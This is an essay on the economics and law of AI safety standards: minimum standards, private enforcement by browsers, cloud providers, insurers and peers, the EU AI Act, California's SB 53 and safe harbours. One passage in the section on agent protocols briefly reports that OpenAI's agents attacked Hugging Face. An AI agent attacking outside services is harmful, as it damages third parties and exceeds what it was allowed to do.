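Kuhn (2007), in *Minimum quality standards and market dominance in vertically differentiated duopoly*, assumes that buyers get a basic benefit from either product, whatever its quality. As this benefit grows relative to what buyers will pay for quality, the low-quality firm overtakes its rival, first in market share and then in profit. A minimum standard reduces welfare when conditions favour the low-quality firm and increases it when they favour the high-quality firm. The AI market may favour the low-quality firm, since a model that writes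 good code is useful to a customer with or without extra safety work.

Valletti and Kuhn measure welfare only for buyers and sellers in the market. If a safety measure also protects many people outside it, a minimum standard could still be worthwhile where they find a loss.

### When safety does not sell

The careful firm's position is different when customers don't care about the safety it provides. Suppose two developers offer models that look identical to customers. Serving a customer costs each developer 10, and the careful one spends another 2 to protect outsiders. The reckless developer can charge just under 12, win every customer and earn almost 2 on each.

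If a standard makes both developers spend the 2, the reckless developer's cost advantage disappears. The careful developer had no safety premium to lose, so the standard raises only its rival's costs. If the standard requires only 1, the reckless developer still has a cost advantage of 1. It can keep taking customers until the careful developer also cuts its spending to 1, so a minimum set too low can become what everyone spends.

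The standard can also help the careful developer. It may already have the staff and tools to meet the requirement, while its rival has to spend 3 to acquire them. The careful developer can then charge just under 13 and win every customer.

Economists call this effect "raising rivals' costs". *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) compares it with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells cheaply to drive out competitors and hopes to recover its losses later. A firm that raises its rivals' costs can profit immediately, even if they stay in business. One of the paper's examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

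Such a strategy pays if, at the dominant firm's original output, it raises the market price by more than it raises the firm's average cost. Suppose a standard adds 3 to what smaller rivals spend on each extra unit and 1 to the dominant firm's average cost.

- If customers buy the same amount at any price, the price rises by 3 and the dominant firm gains 2 per unit.
- If customers respond to a price change as strongly as the smaller rivals do, the price rises by 1.5, and the firm still gains.
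- If customers respond three times as strongly, the price rises by only 0.75, and the standard costs the firm more than it brings in.

The wider effects are harder to predict, and total welfare may rise or fall. In *Cost-Raising Strategies* (1986), Salop and Scheffman showed that the price can even fall, and that the smaller rivals' profits can rise if a higher price more than covers their extra costs.

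A minimum standard that raises a rival's costs can protect a careful developer or help a dominant one exclude competitors, depending on what the extra spending achieves. Requiring the rival to secure its models against theft makes outsiders safer, but requiring paperwork that the dominant firm already has raises the rival's costs without making anyone safer. In either case, the standard levels costs only if the rival complies.

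### Which company has to meet the standard?

The safety of an AI product often depends on more than one company. A frontier developer may sell access to a general model, which another firm adapts for a task such as medical screening. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) found that a weak minimum safety requirement that applies only to the adapting firm can make the final product less safe.

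In the paper's simplest model, the developer first brings the technology to some level of safety, and the adapting firm may then add more. The two share revenue that rises with the final level. In one example, revenue equals that level, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. With an equal split and no regulation, each adds 0.25, so the product's safety reaches 0.5 and each company makes a profit of 0.1875.

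Suppose a regulator requires the adapting firm to deliver at least 0.49. The developer can then stop contributing, because the adapting firm has to reach that minimum anyway. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, the adapting firm's falls to about 0.005, and the product ends up at 0.49. If the developer kept doing its share, it would still earn only 0.1875, so the rule has also made caution more expensive for it.

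The drop in safety is small here, but a lower floor can cause a larger one. With the same numbers and an equal split, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety, and one just above 0.375 reduces it by about a quarter. A floor below 0.375 has no effect, because the developer earns more by contributing as before.

Requirements on both companies can solve the problem. If the developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the final product must reach 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25. An informal agreement would not work, because once the developer had done its part, the adapting firm would earn more by adding less safety than it had promised. Laufer and colleagues therefore describe regulation as a commitment device that companies may have reason to request.

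Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds that a minimum standard does not backfire in this way. In the paper's model, one developer supplies several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot. The agencies lose reputation or face fines when accidents happen, such as the chatbot giving bad legal advice. Both the agencies and the developer can invest in safety training, and a minimum requirement on either never reduces their combined level of safety investment.

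Tsoy attributes the different result to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The timing of negotiations may also matter. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the companies agree how to share revenue before the developer does its safety work. In Tsoy's model, they negotiate the fee afterwards, so a developer that leaves more work to its customers cannot charge them as much. A weak rule aimed at firms that adapt a model is probably less risky where contracts reward the developer for making the model safer.

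In Tsoy's analysis, competition generally leads downstream firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit, because fewer accidents lower a firm's costs and help it take business from rivals. The developer may invest too little, since it gets only part of the benefit. A very strict requirement could make firms abandon the AI model or drive the developer out of the market.

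Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement and excludes catastrophic risks. The firms in the model also pay for the accidents they cause, so the model's encouraging result about competition does not apply to harm that falls mainly on strangers.

### Does safety win customers?

Anthropic has popularised the idea of a "race to the top", in which a leading developer shows that safety and commercial success go together, and competition pushes its rivals to follow. If this works for every kind of safety, the careful developer has little need for a standard.

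Anthropic's commercial success fits the idea but doesn't prove it. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put the company ahead of OpenAI and xAI's owner, SpaceX, in June and credited its early focus on business customers. Those customers may well value reliability and security, but they may also have chosen Anthropic because its models were good at the work they needed done.

Later results suggest that capability matters a great deal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion, which was slow by the company's standards. He attributes the slow growth largely to a period when its models compared poorly with competitors' in practical quality. This is one commentator's reading of one quarter, but nothing in it suggests that a reputation for safety made up for weaker products.

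That reputation can also hurt the company. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors its position on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". *Two Anthropics* (2026), an analysis on a personal website, reports that Anthropic's refusal to relax its restrictions on military use led to a dispute over government contracts and a court fight.

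A race to the top also requires rivals to copy the careful company because they fear losing business to it. Other developers have adopted safety frameworks similar to Anthropic's, but *Two Anthropics* points out that pressure from regulators could explain this equally well. Meta, at least, was also slow to adopt one, publishing its framework 17 months after Anthropic.

A company gives up much less by publishing a framework than by stopping work on a model. According to the newsletter Memorandum, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, defended dropping the promise to pause by telling TIME that a pause by Anthropic alone would only change who led the race. He evidently did not expect competition to make less careful companies pause too.

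The race to the top is therefore most plausible for safety that customers notice and value. Once one developer makes its model more reliable, the others have to catch up or lose sales. But Ronnen's result implies that a minimum standard for this kind of safety would hurt the leader by helping its rivals close the gap. A developer that profits from being visibly more reliable has a commercial reason to oppose a demanding reliability standard.

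The same developer may want a standard for measures that protect outsiders, because such measures attract few customers and a standard would make its rivals pay for them too. Mowshowitz read Anthropic's filing this way. He thought the company would accept outside evaluators even if its rivals did not, but would slow development only if the whole industry did. A month later, though, Anthropic delayed a model on its own.

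## What makes a firm keep to a standard that no law requires?

If no law makes a reckless developer follow a standard, someone else must be able to withhold something it needs, such as customers, insurance or computing power. Such a refusal increases L, the loss from being caught, in the compliance condition. The threat of refusal works only if the developer believes it, and it is most believable when whoever makes it would gain by carrying it out.

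### Browsers and card networks

When someone opens a bank's website, the browser checks a digital certificate to make sure the site belongs to the bank. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and each browser maker decides which authorities to trust. If a browser maker stops trusting an authority, visitors to sites that use its certificates see a security warning instead of the page, and few website owners will pay for a certificate that frightens visitors away.

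Authorities and browser makers agree on common rules in a group called the CA/Browser Forum, but it is the browser makers who punish authorities that break them. In 2011, an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and issued false certificates for Google and other sites. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, which went bankrupt within weeks. In 2017, Google decided to phase out Chrome's trust in certificates from even Symantec, one of the largest authorities, and it finished doing so in 2018.

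Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) set out a plan for Chrome to block new certificates from Entrust, another authority, starting on November 12 of that year. Google complained of six years of "compliance failures" and "unmet improvement commitments", in a passage that Tsai quotes in *Chrome's Entrust Certificate Distrust*, but alleged nothing as dramatic as the DigiNotar break-in. An authority can survive an honest mistake. DigiCert (2024), a rival of Entrust, explains that the authority should disclose what happened, revoke the faulty certificates and help others learn from the error.

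Google lost very little by punishing Entrust. Chrome went on accepting certificates that Entrust had issued before the deadline, so websites kept working while their owners found another authority. Several competitors were eager for their business. DigiCert offered a webinar called *The Entrust Distrust* and advertised that it had already helped thousands of customers through the Symantec change. Breaches are also easy to find, because Chrome accepts new certificates only if they appear in public logs, where anyone can look for mistakes.

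Visa, Mastercard and the other card networks have a similar power over shops. Their security standard, PCI DSS, specifies how a business must protect the card numbers it handles. If a shop breaches the standard, a network can fine the bank that processes the shop's payments. The bank usually passes the fine on to the shop, and it can also stop processing the shop's card payments. Banks and networks benefit from being strict because stolen card numbers lead to fraud, which they often pay for. Most shops would struggle without card payments, while losing one shop makes little difference to a network.

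### Could a cloud company discipline an AI developer?

Frontier developers depend on the companies that supply their computing power. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst points out that Anthropic can't sell its product without the capacity to run it. A chip maker can only refuse future orders, but a cloud company can switch off computers that the developer is already using, if the contract allows it.

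xAI, the AI division of SpaceX, is one of Anthropic's suppliers and could do it serious harm by refusing service. According to PitchBook (2026), either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice, and an emergency move to other suppliers would cost Anthropic an estimated $3 billion to $5 billion. But xAI would give up $15 billion a year, based on the reported contract value of $1.25 billion a month in Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*.

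xAI also builds competing models. If it cut off Anthropic for breaching a safety standard, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether safety was the real reason. It might even have a motive to allege a breach when there was none.

Amazon and Google have a different conflict of interest, because they are investors in Anthropic as well as suppliers. Futurum's *Will Anthropic’s Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* reports a valuation of $965 billion after a funding round in 2026. If a cut-off reduced that valuation by a tenth, an investor with, say, a 10% stake would lose almost $10 billion. Google, like xAI, also competes with Anthropic.

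A cloud company loses little by dropping a small startup as a customer, so safety conditions in cloud contracts would be easiest to enforce against small developers. However, the most capable models come from large developers.

The protocols that connect AI agents to other services may resemble web certificates more closely. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks, such as booking a flight, rather than just answering questions. Many agents use the Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, to reach outside tools and data. It is a compatibility standard, so developers already have a commercial reason to use it.

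A bank could refuse to deal with any agent that lacked a recognised safety certificate. It would have reason to, because a badly behaved agent could empty its customers' accounts, and it would lose little business if most agents qualified. If enough banks, shops and email services did the same, an uncertified agent would be much less useful. This would put pressure on developers to make agents behave well towards the services they connect to, but not necessarily to protect a model against theft or to test whether it could help someone build a weapon.

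A protocol also cannot stop an agent that breaks in. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face had little leverage over OpenAI because the two had no contract, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), by the think tank CSIS. Hugging Face asked for a full log of what the agents had done and $100 million worth of computing power for community defences, but OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS published its paper.

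### Large buyers

Carmakers commonly require their parts suppliers to be certified to IATF 16949, a quality-management standard. A faulty brake part can force a carmaker to recall thousands of cars, so carmakers gain by turning away careless suppliers, as long as they can buy the part elsewhere.

Companies that buy frontier AI have fewer alternatives. CSIS reports that even large corporate customers accept terms from AI developers that they would refuse from any other kind of supplier. OpenAI's standard business terms, for example, limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, with exceptions such as copyright claims. Under that limit, a company that paid $100,000 and lost $5 million could recover at most $100,000. Customers who can't negotiate compensation for their own losses are unlikely to persuade developers to protect other people.

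Governments are larger buyers, and they can punish a developer. Fortune (2026) reported that by June 2026 the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, had moved at least two thirds of its AI work to other systems after a dispute with Anthropic over the company's limits on military use. In that case, the buyer penalized caution. A government that wanted a safety standard could use the same power to demand one.

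Buyers also exert pressure indirectly by asking for proof of insurance. CSIS says business customers routinely turn away suppliers without the relevant cover. An insurer that attaches safety conditions to that cover can influence a supplier even if the customer knows nothing about safety.

### How insurers came to write standards

In the early 1890s, electric lighting was new and often caused fires, and insurers had to pay for the damage. William Merrill, an engineer who had inspected the wiring at the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago, opened a small testing laboratory in 1894 with insurers' money. It grew into Underwriters Laboratories, whose UL mark still appears on electrical goods. Fire insurers also founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, which still drafts many of the fire codes used across the United States.

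An insurer can refuse to cover a building with unsafe wiring, or charge its owner more. It has an incentive to do so because it has to pay if an insured building burns. The owner may need the insurance to get a mortgage or find tenants, and so has reason to meet the insurer's standard.

Insurance can also make a company less careful, because someone else will pay for its accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. Suppose a company faces a 1% chance each year of an accident that would cost it $1 billion, and a precaution costing $4 million would halve that chance. The precaution saves an average of $5 million a year, so it is worth taking. But if a policy covers the whole loss at a fixed premium, the precaution no longer saves the company anything. The insurer can restore the incentive by charging $5 million less to customers who take the precaution.

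Insurance can even make a company more careful than it would be without cover. Suppose the company wrongly believes that the chance of an accident is only 0.1%. It expects the precaution to save just $0.5 million, so it doesn't take it. An insurer that knows the true risk will still offer the $5 million discount, and the company will take the precaution to get the discount.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) calls this improvement a net regulatory effect and looks for the conditions that produce it. Insurers can do the most good where companies would otherwise take too little care. Trout expects frontier AI developers to take too little care to prevent rare catastrophes that harm outsiders, but not everyday failures, which already lose them customers. Insurers also work harder to prevent losses when they specialise in one industry and cover a few large customers rather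 than thousands of small ones.

Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, but completed the research before joining and received no funding from the company.

Cyber insurance is the closest recent precedent, and its record is mixed. An article on the OECD's AI policy website, *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, says applicants fill in a long questionnaire about their safeguards and pay lower premiums if those safeguards are good. Tech Policy Press's *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with helping to spread multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password.

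CSIS cites a much less favourable study by the legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity researcher Josephine Wolff. They found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked shallow questions and enforced their requirements inconsistently. The insurers also paid many ransoms, which arguably financed further attacks. An insurer with stricter requirements than its competitors risks losing customers to them, much as a careful AI developer does.

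### What AI insurance covers

Many insurers are refusing to cover AI. CSIS counts more than 60 that filed for permission to exclude AI from their policies in 2026. One proposed exclusion applies to any claim that involves "any actual or alleged use" of AI. In November, *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that exclusions were spreading through both general and professional liability policies.

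When insurers exclude all AI-related losses, the exclusion gives companies no reason to follow a standard, because no amount of care will restore their coverage. Insurers exclude AI partly because they can't see how their customers use it. They also fear that one fault in a widely used model could cause losses at thousands of companies at once, whereas ordinary insurance relies on most customers not having an accident in the same year.

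A few insurers offer cover in return for evidence of safety. Munich Re agrees an error rate with the customer and pays if the AI system exceeds it. Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026) reported in November that Cowbell had announced a policy for US businesses that use AI agents.

AIUC has gone further by writing its own standard for agents, AIUC-1. According to LRQA, a company that offers services connected with the scheme, it combines an audit of policies and technical safeguards with thousands of simulated attacks every quarter. These attacks include jailbreaks, which trick a model into ignoring its restrictions, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in material that an agent reads. The voice company ElevenLabs was the first to get insurance based on the certificate, according to InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent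 Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. Since June 2026, companies have also been able to show the AIUC-1 mark in a registry of cloud providers that the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) runs for corporate buyers.

AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this with the credit rating agencies, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if a certified agent caused damage. That incentive distinguishes AIUC from a rating agency, but it applies only to damage for which AIUC has to pay. Fortune (2025) reported at AIUC's launch that its investors included Ben Mann, a cofounder of Anthropic.

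AIUC-1 mostly addresses failures that a business customer would notice in an agent. A frontier developer can sell the agent's underlying model without any such certificate. To influence how that developer trains and guards its models, an insurer would have to insure the developer itself, for much larger sums.

| Amount | What it represents |
|---|---|
| $50 million | The most that AIUC covers for one customer, according to CSIS |
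| $300 million | OpenAI's reported cover for emerging AI risks |
| $500 million | The level well above which Trout expects insurers to stop offering catastrophe cover for frontier AI |
| $1.5 billion | Anthropic's settlement of a copyright lawsuit |
| $2 billion | The minimum cover Trout suggests that frontier developers should have to buy |
| $20 billion | Trout's upper estimate of the commercial insurance one company can buy in any industry |

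Sellers (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover the copyright settlement. The company also warned prospective investors that a catastrophe could exceed what insurers can cover. Its $965 billion valuation is not far below the combined surplus of all US property and casualty insurers (the money they hold beyond what they owe), which Trout puts at $1.1 trillion.

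Insurers told Trout they might charge 6% to 10% of the policy limit each year for a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover. For $300 million of cover, that would be $18 million to $30 million. Anthropic took in about $183 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so the annual premium would equal less than four hours' revenue. A discount for good conduct would hardly affect when such a company releases a model.

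Trout makes a similar point about liability. A company that can't pay for the damage it causes has too little reason to prevent it, and some AI startups might have gone bankrupt if they had owed $20 billion. But Trout doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would act very differently if their companies had to keep that much cash in reserve, because the race for market share matters more to them. Insurers would then have to influence developers mainly by setting conditions, such as refusing cover until a developer adopts a particular safeguard.

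Even a refusal of coverage may have little effect on a company that can do without an insurer. Econofact reports that some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims. Others can use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for other technology risks, and OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered them. A captive has little independence from its parent, whose conduct it would need to question.

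Insurers may also not know what to ask for. Trout accepts that they would struggle to judge which developers are riskier. They could base premiums on something easy to measure, such as the scale of a developer's operations, but that would encourage developers to do less rather than to be more careful.

Trout therefore proposes that the law require a few frontier developers to buy large policies against named catastrophes, and that it not accept policies from captive insurers. Such a mandate would no longer be purely private pressure. Trout prefers a mutual insurer, which its customers own together, so each developer would have a financial interest in the others' safety, as the owners of US nuclear plants already do.

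### Rivals who police one another

The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in March 1979 damaged the reputation of every company that ran a reactor. Within weeks, industry leaders concluded that they needed "a mechanism to help each other focus on safety", as they later told the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). That year they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* attributes their commitment to their recognition that each company's actions affect all the others.

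The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends experienced staff to inspect each US nuclear plant and gives the plant a confidential rating. Chief executives learn how their plants compare with their peers' plants. *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (Claims Journal, 2010) attributes INPO's influence to private criticism and the involvement of top executives, rather than to fines or public embarrassment. Confidentiality makes it easier for staff to be frank about problems, but it also prevents outsiders from using the ratings to choose a safer company.

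INPO also has more forceful allies. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, covers only INPO members and considers the inspections when setting premiums. The NRC can take away a plant's licence. Trout recounts a case in which INPO forced out a plant owner's chief executive and chief operating officer by passing damaging information to the NRC.

Safety also turned out to save the plants money. Jeff Place, an INPO executive, told Camacho (2026) for *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* that even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. US reactors ran about 60% of the time in the year after the accident, and more than 90% by the late 2000s. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place gives the companies' own staff most of the credit for the improvement.

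AI developers share a reputation too, and a disaster at one could bring public anger and strict rules on all of them. They already have an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, but Trout thinks it is still very far from resembling INPO. In 1979, most US electricity companies served separate regions, so they could share their problems without helping a competitor. Frontier developers sell to the same customers, so one that admitted a weakness to its peers would be revealing it to competitors.

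Even in the nuclear industry, peer pressure is weaker on newcomers. Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a US government programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers, although several others said they might. Most developers of new reactors have never built a reactor, so they have not seen how INPO's methods improve reliability. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, one of the nine, said it was too early to commit fully to INPO's framework because the company did not yet know how the NRC would oversee small commercial reactors.

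## What changes when the law relies on a standard?

Aalo was free to wait because INPO's framework is voluntary. A law can remove that freedom by setting a goal and leaving the technical details of how to reach it to a standard. The European Union has long used this method for products such as toys and lifts, and now uses it for AI. American law mostly relies on standards less directly, although three bills before Congress could change that.

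### From a request to a presumption

The EU's AI Act describes in general terms what a high-risk AI system must achieve. High-risk systems are those that could seriously harm people's health, safety or rights, such as software that ranks job applicants. The Act requires them to be accurate to an "appropriate" level, for example, but gives no figure. A harmonised standard, which is a European standard written at the European Commission's request to support a law, can supply the missing detail. The European Commission explains how such a standard gains legal force:

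1. The Commission sends the European standards bodies a request that lists the topics to cover. For AI there are ten, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity.
2. A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC drafts the standards. Commission officials attend its meetings but do not write the text.
3. CEN and CENELEC publish the finished standard.
4. The Commission checks the standard against the Act. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws.
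5. Under Article 40 of the Act, a system that follows the cited standard then benefits from a presumption of conformity. Authorities must assume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they can show otherwise.

The last step changes who has to prove what. Without a cited standard, a company has to convince the authorities that its hiring software is accurate enough. With one, the company shows that it followed the standard, and an authority that disagrees has to prove the software falls short. A company may still use another method, but it must prove that the method satisfies the law. The Act still applies to a reckless company that ignores the standard, whereas a nuclear company that ignores INPO's framework may face no legal consequence.

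The system depends on the standards being ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) reports that CEN and CENELEC missed two deadlines, which was one reason the EU postponed its high-risk rules. The rules now apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate. The drafting has also drawn complaints about secrecy, and the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

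### When can a company assess itself?

Conformity assessment is any procedure for showing that a product meets its requirements. Article 43 of the Act decides who carries it out.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale? |
|---|---|
| Most listed uses, such as hiring or credit scoring | The company that provides the system |
| Biometrics, such as face recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent Commission specifications; otherwise an outside body |
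| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires, often an outside body |

The outside assessors are called notified bodies because national governments notify the Commission that these assessors are competent. A company that assesses itself must check its technical documents and quality management against the Act, sign a declaration and put the CE mark on its product. Authorities may inspect the product later.

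A biometrics company therefore has a commercial reason to follow the standards, since it can avoid the expense and delay of an outside assessment. In the compliance condition, this saving is part of B, the benefit of certified status, although here the company needs no certificate. But a company that cuts corners is less likely to be caught if it assesses itself. A hiring company can assess itself whether or not it follows the standards, so their main value to it is the presumption.

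### What EN 18286 requires

The first standard written for the Act is EN 18286:2026, which covers quality management systems, the procedures an organisation uses to control its work. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains that the standard covers how to define, implement and maintain such a system in any sector. The Estonian standards body, EVS, links the standard to Article 17 of the Act, which lists what the system must include.

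Under Article 17, the maker of hiring software needs written procedures for designing and testing the software, managing its data and assessing its risks. The maker must also monitor the software after sale, report serious incidents, keep records and name the people responsible for each task. If customers discover that the software has started rejecting qualified women, someone at the company should already be responsible for investigating and telling the authorities.

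EN 18286 is a management-system standard, like ISO 42001, so it does not set a maximum error rate for the software. A company can't use an ISO 42001 certificate instead. The Commission requested a new standard because the goals and definitions in ISO 42001 do not match the quality management that the Act requires.

EN 18286 gained no special legal status when CEN and CENELEC published it, but the Commission has since cited it. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, lists the standard as adopted on July 12, 2026, and legally effective from October 14, after the Commission's Implementing Decision 2026/2274 appeared in the Official Journal. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced the citation on October 19. The other harmonised standards were still unfinished that month, so a biometrics company could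 not yet use them to avoid an outside assessment.

The scope of the presumption is less clear. In its revised request to the standards bodies, the European Commission says the presumption covers Articles 9 to 15, which set requirements for the AI system. Article 17 sets duties for the company that provides the system. A lawyer could therefore argue that following EN 18286 creates no presumption that a company meets those duties, but the Commission would then have had little reason to cite the standard.

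The standard also does little about the race between frontier developers, because it is mainly for companies that sell high-risk systems. A general model becomes part of such a system only when someone adapts it for a use like hiring. Laufer and colleagues found that safety can fall when a weak requirement applies only to the firm that adapts a model. The AI Act reduces that danger by imposing separate duties on the developers of general models.

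### A code for general-purpose models

No harmonised standard covers those duties, and by October 2026 the Commission had not requested one. Instead, it points developers to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which they can choose whether to sign. Independent experts drafted the code with input from companies, researchers and campaigners, and the Commission published it in July 2025.

Two chapters deal with transparency and copyright. A third, on safety and security, applies to models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Signatories promise to write a safety framework, assess the model's risks before release, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

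One of the commitments deals directly with the safety cost. DG CNECT's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a developer must decide who oversees risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance that it is adequate. The developer must then give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, so appointing a safety director with no budget doesn't satisfy the commitment.

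Developers still have considerable freedom, because each sets its own criteria for how much risk is acceptable. One may delay a model after a worrying test result while another releases a similar model, and both may be following the code. The careful developer can therefore still fall behind.

A signatory can use the code to show that it complies with the Act, but the code gives no presumption of conformity. A developer that refuses to sign has the same legal duties and must find another way to show that it meets them. In 2025, Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

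Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with steady sales, 3% of annual turnover is about 11 days of sales. A developer that expected to gain several weeks' lead over its rivals by breaking the rules might consider the fine worth paying. The Commission's power to have a model restricted or withdrawn from the European market is a stronger deterrent, because the developer would lose the sales it hoped to gain by breaking the rules.

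### California's published frameworks

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks.

SB 53 requires the developer to describe in its framework how it incorporates national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices. The law doesn't say which standards to use or how closely to follow them. Two developers could name the same standard and use very different tests, as long as each explained its approach.

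Once a developer publishes its framework, SB 53 requires the developer to follow it. This makes a voluntary commitment enforceable for as long as it stays in the framework. The developer can still weaken the framework, but it must publish the new version and explain any important change within 30 days. The law was already in force when Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026.

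The law may also discourage developers from promising much. If a company commits to a particular test before every release, skipping it once is a clear violation, whereas a violation is much harder to prove if the company promised only "appropriate testing." The penalty is small in either case, at most $1 million per violation, or about eight minutes of Anthropic's sales at its third-quarter 2026 rate.

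*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a different purpose for SB 53. Lawmakers may entrench ineffective rules if they act too early, or leave people unprotected if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose evidence and gives public bodies the means to check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. This approach could help lawmakers write a better standard later, but until they do, the careful developer's rivals can choose cheaper practices.

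### What if the whole industry is careless?

American courts can rely on a standard even when no statute mentions it. A person who sues for negligence must show that the defendant took less than reasonable care. A company's failure to follow a recognised safety standard can be evidence against it, and compliance can be evidence in its favour. But doing what everyone else in the industry does is not a complete defence, as a federal appeals court in New York held in the classic 1932 case *The T.J. Hooper*.

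In March 1928, two tugs, the *T.J. Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when a gale sank two of the barges. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their captains missed weather warnings that could have led them to seek shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios, but Judge Learned Hand held the tugs liable because a receiver was cheap and could have prevented the loss. He wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires.

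By the same reasoning, a court could find a frontier developer negligent for omitting an affordable precaution, even if no competitor took it and the industry standard did not require it. Developers therefore have some reason to do more than the standard requires, particularly if they helped to write it.

The threat of liability is weaker for AI than it was for tugs. Everyone understood what a weather warning could do, but experts may disagree about whether a particular test would have revealed a model's fault. Someone who suffers harm also has to trace it to something the developer failed to do, which is difficult if several models and companies were involved. And, as Trout pointed out, a developer can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

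### When following a framework is a defence

Some states have given compliance more legal weight than it had in *The T.J. Hooper*. Under a 2018 Ohio law, a business sued for negligence after a data breach has a defence if its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency. Lawyers call this kind of protection a safe harbour.

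Texas has applied the idea to AI in its Responsible AI Governance Act, which has been in force since January 2026 and bans certain harmful uses, such as building a system to encourage suicide. A company has a defence if it discovers a violation through internal review and substantially complies with NIST's risk management framework for generative AI or another recognised framework. Colorado's AI law, as first passed in 2024, offered a similar defence to companies that found and fixed a violation, and it named ISO 42001 as one of the frameworks they could follow. Both defences reward companies for looking for their own mistakes, which a defence based only on holding a certificate would not do.

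A safe harbour can make companies either more careful or less careful, depending on how much they would otherwise have to pay. Suppose a developer's model would cause an average of $20 million of harm to outsiders each year. Following a standard costs $4 million and cuts the harm to $10 million. A further precaution costs $3 million and cuts the harm to $5 million.

If the developer has to pay for all the harm, it takes both precautions, because each saves more than it costs. If the law excuses every developer that follows the standard, the developer takes only the precaution the standard requires, because the further one would cost $3 million and save it nothing. The expected harm is then $10 million instead of $5 million.

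The result is different if victims recover only a quarter of their losses. A developer that takes no precautions then expects to pay $5 million. Following the standard would cost $4 million and reduce that payment by only $2.5 million, so the developer doesn't follow it. With a safe harbour, following the standard removes the whole $5 million, so it is worth spending the $4 million.

| What the developer pays for | Expected harm without a safe harbour | Expected harm with a safe harbour |
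|---|---|---|
| All harm | $5 million | $10 million |
| A quarter of the harm | $20 million | $10 million |

The second row probably describes catastrophic risks from frontier AI better than the first, because a developer is least able to pay for that kind of harm. In that row, the safe harbour also helps a careful developer that takes both precautions for its own reasons. It raises the rival's spending on precautions from nothing to $4 million, so the careful developer's extra cost falls from $7 million to $3 million.

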